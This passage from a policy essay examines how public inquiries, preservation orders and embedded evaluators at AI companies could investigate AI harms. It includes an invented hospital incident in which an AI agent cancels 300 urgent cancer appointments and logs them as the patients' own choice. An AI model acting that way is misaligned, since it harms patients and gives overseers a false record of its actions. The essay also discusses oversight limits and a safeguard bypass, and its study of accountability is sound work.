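The last choice is a body that tracks how governments respond to recommendations, like Australia's implementation monitors, so that accepted ones are not forgotten. After the Grenfell inquiry asked for a public record of recommendations, the British government set up a web page, but in November 2025 the page covered only four inquiries. A tracking body needs staff for years after the public has lost interest. For AI, it would also need to close recommendations that a new product had made pointless, without letting companies use that as an excuse.

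If a government could adopt only one of the seven, it should probably choose the preservation order, because nobody can recover evidence that a company has permanently deleted. The others still have some value when they come late.

### An invented incident, with a new model every two months

The incident and dates below are invented for illustration. Several British hospitals use an AI agent from an American developer to manage appointments. A nurse discovers that the agent has cancelled 300 urgent cancer appointments and recorded each cancellation as the patient's own decision. A permanent investigation body with legal powers takes the case.

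The developer releases a new model every 60 days and withdraws each one after 396 days, the average lifetime of the three Claude models in the earlier table. Model 1, which was running the agent, came out ten days before the nurse's discovery.

| Day | Newest model | What the body could publish | What would need retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Model 1 | A notice of the investigation and its preservation orders, with a warning to other hospitals | Nothing yet |
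| 30 | Model 1 | The number of cancellations, the version involved and what the logs record, but no cause | Nothing, unless the developer has changed the instructions or filters |
| 90 | Model 2 | Interim findings on the immediate cause, gaps in the law, and the companies' replies | Model 2, which is 40 days old |
| 180 | Model 4 | The cause, with recommendations to named bodies and dates for their replies | Models 3 and 4 |
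| 730 | Model 13 | Patients' accounts, who knew what and when, and how each body has responded | Any claim about Models 7 to 13, which are still in service |

The hospitals have their own logs and the instructions they gave the agent, so the body could write much of the 30-day report even if the developer contested a demand for its files. The body would have to state in the report that it did not yet know whether the model, the instructions or the hospitals' booking software was at fault. Meanwhile, hospitals could require a person to approve every cancellation, which would be a sensible precaution whichever was at fault.

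The 180-day report is the hardest to time. Model 4 would be ten days old, so the body would probably have to publish its findings on Models 1 to 3 and list Model 4 as untested. Waiting would not solve the problem, because Model 5 would be released on day 230.

Retesting every new model also takes many attempts and can still miss a fault. If the agent wrongly cancels one appointment in 1,000, the body would need about 3,000 attempts per model for a 95 per cent chance of catching the fault, or 36,000 for the 12 successors to Model 1 that would appear over two years. If all 12 still had the fault at the same rate, the body would still have about a 46 per cent chance of wrongly clearing at least one (1 minus 0.95 to the power of 12). It would do better to find the conditions that trigger the fault and test those.

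The developer would have withdrawn Model 1 on day 386, so by day 730 the body could run it only because of the order it made on day 0. But the final report would depend less on the model than the earlier reports. It would mainly explain why the hospitals trusted the agent, whether anyone had ignored a warning, and how the missed appointments affected patients.

### What assessors inside the companies can do

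A public inquiry usually starts after harm has occurred, while an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with continuing access inside an AI company, could notice a problem during training. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the work, but the Medicare breach supports it, since that also involved a model still in training.

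In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study how AI models behave. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements.

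Independent verification organisations would be licensed outside bodies that check AI systems. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a law California passed in September 2026 lets organisations qualify for this role but does not require developers to use them. Illinois will require annual outside audits of the largest developers from 2028, and a bill in Congress would require an assessment every six months. At the 2026 pace, Anthropic would release about six Opus models between annual audits, or about three between six-monthly assessments.

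In September 2026, companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with external auditors or evaluators. Six companies are due to hire auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The first minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

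| Who checks | Access | Duration or frequency | Right to publish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with laptops, office space and internal tools | Ongoing | Anthropic has no veto but can redact some information | Anthropic could end the arrangement |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, within an agreed scope | Four months | Yes, but OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | Studies only whether models undermine alignment or controls |
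| Transluce at OpenAI | On-site review of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Yes, but OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | Covers one set of tests |
| Verification organisations | Depends on the law and the contract | Yearly or six-monthly under some laws and bills | Varies | Findings apply to one version in one setting |
| Auditors under the accord | Depends on the contract | Companies must hire them by the end of 2026 | Depends on the contract | The accord is voluntary |
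| Statutory public inquiry (UK) | Can compel witnesses and documents, with little reach abroad | Usually years | Publishes a report, usually after public hearings | Cannot order anyone to change a product |

Assessors' rights to publish improved during 2026. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) before METR could publish it. Anthropic could veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In October, Anthropic announced terms that removed the veto and limited redactions to a few categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built.

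Redaction can still hide a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which seems broader than the October categories. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and explain that some relied on hidden evidence. That is much better than publishing nothing, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

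OpenAI's pilot is more limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described it as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the four assessors were good choices but said the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. He also noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise.

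In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges is right that an organisation working at Anthropic's invitation is not a regulator. But METR was willing to contradict Anthropic about the early warning threshold, which is some evidence that it can disagree with the company despite relying on that invitation.

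Assessors' biggest limitation is that they see only the developer's side. In the invented incident, METR could examine the model but could not question the hospital managers or the ministers who had encouraged them to buy it. Even an official watchdog's remit can be too narrow. Rob Behrens, then Britain's health ombudsman, told the Thirlwall Inquiry that his office could not widen its investigation to cover a pattern of deaths at a hospital. The families waited four more years for a public inquiry that could examine the pattern.

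A public inquiry can also question people in public without a company's consent and hear from those who suffered harm. It could work with embedded assessors, who would be well placed to retest new models and explain what the company had redacted. The assessors' contracts would need to state from the start that confidentiality does not stop them from answering an inquiry's questions.

### The case for a slow inquiry

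Some of the time inquiries take is well spent. A person facing public criticism should see the evidence and have time to answer it. Bereaved families may need time before they can testify, and may not trust a report that appears before anyone has listened to them. *The New Politics of Public Inquiries* (Flinders, 2024) describes a newer view in which social healing and collective catharsis are core functions of inquiries, alongside assigning blame and learning lessons.

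The strongest argument against a 180-day report is that organisations sometimes hide the most important evidence. The crush at Hillsborough football stadium in 1989 led to the deaths of 97 Liverpool supporters. Police officers lied and changed witness statements, and an independent panel did not expose the full extent of the cover-up until 2012. An inquiry limited to 180 days could not have uncovered it. An AI company could also withhold an embarrassing test result for years, until a former employee discloses it or a court orders its release.

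An inquiry needs time to criticise people fairly, but it can publish an earlier report that counts cancelled appointments or identifies a missing law. It can also start collecting accounts in the first weeks from victims who are ready, giving them support, and accept accounts from others later.

It is also uncertain whether slow inquiries heal anyone. Ireton argues that inquiries were never designed to provide catharsis, and that expecting it sets them up to fail. The Institute for Government points out that victims may campaign for years to get an inquiry, then wait several more for its report. According to Williams, nobody has systematically studied whether inquiries make victims feel heard or restore public trust, so neither side can prove its case.

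The argument about hidden documents is much harder to answer. But waiting carries a risk with AI that it did not carry at Hillsborough, because the company's logs may be gone by the time any hidden papers emerge. The best compromise is to preserve evidence immediately, publish what is already clear, and let the inquiry reopen its findings if new documents appear.

### The case that an inquiry is the wrong tool

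Critics could accept all these reforms and still prefer to spend the money elsewhere, such as on testing. According to the Institute for Government, the average British inquiry cost £8.2 million between 2005 and 2014, and £69.4 million in the following ten years. Inquiries only advise, and Ireton describes them as part of the political system, not a legal process. A minister can also announce an inquiry to put off a decision.

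Governments can act much faster when they want to. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from that model and from Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez recounts that Anthropic trained a filter to block the safeguard bypass that had worried officials, and Fable 5 was back worldwide by 1 July, 19 days after the order.

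Yet the same episode shows that a government can act fast without making its evidence public. Officials never disclosed a specific national security finding, while Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. The public cannot tell who was right. An independent inquiry could investigate that, whereas neither the government nor an assessor working inside Anthropic would seem neutral.

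Fast action is also uncommon. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that in about 80 per cent of them nobody had stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped it, what was missing in cases of economic, social and information harm was mostly legal or institutional, such as the authority to order a halt. Two AI models classified the incidents, so some classifications may be wrong. But if the pattern is roughly right, a short policy inquiry can identify many of the gaps.

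Inquiries can cost far less than £69 million. New Zealand's narrowest type costs the equivalent of about £1.5 million on average. This is partly because such inquiries examine smaller questions, which is also why they would suit AI.

The critics are right about many technical faults. If one model version has a defect that its developer can fix, a regulator or accident investigator should handle it, and a public inquiry would add little. An inquiry is worth its cost when several organisations blame one another, when the government may share responsibility, or when other bodies have looked for the answer and failed to find it. Williams would generally require that a public body had failed to prevent the harm or to provide a remedy. For a private AI company's product, this test would depend on whether any public body was responsible for preventing that harm. At present that is often unclear,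 and an inquiry may be needed to settle it.
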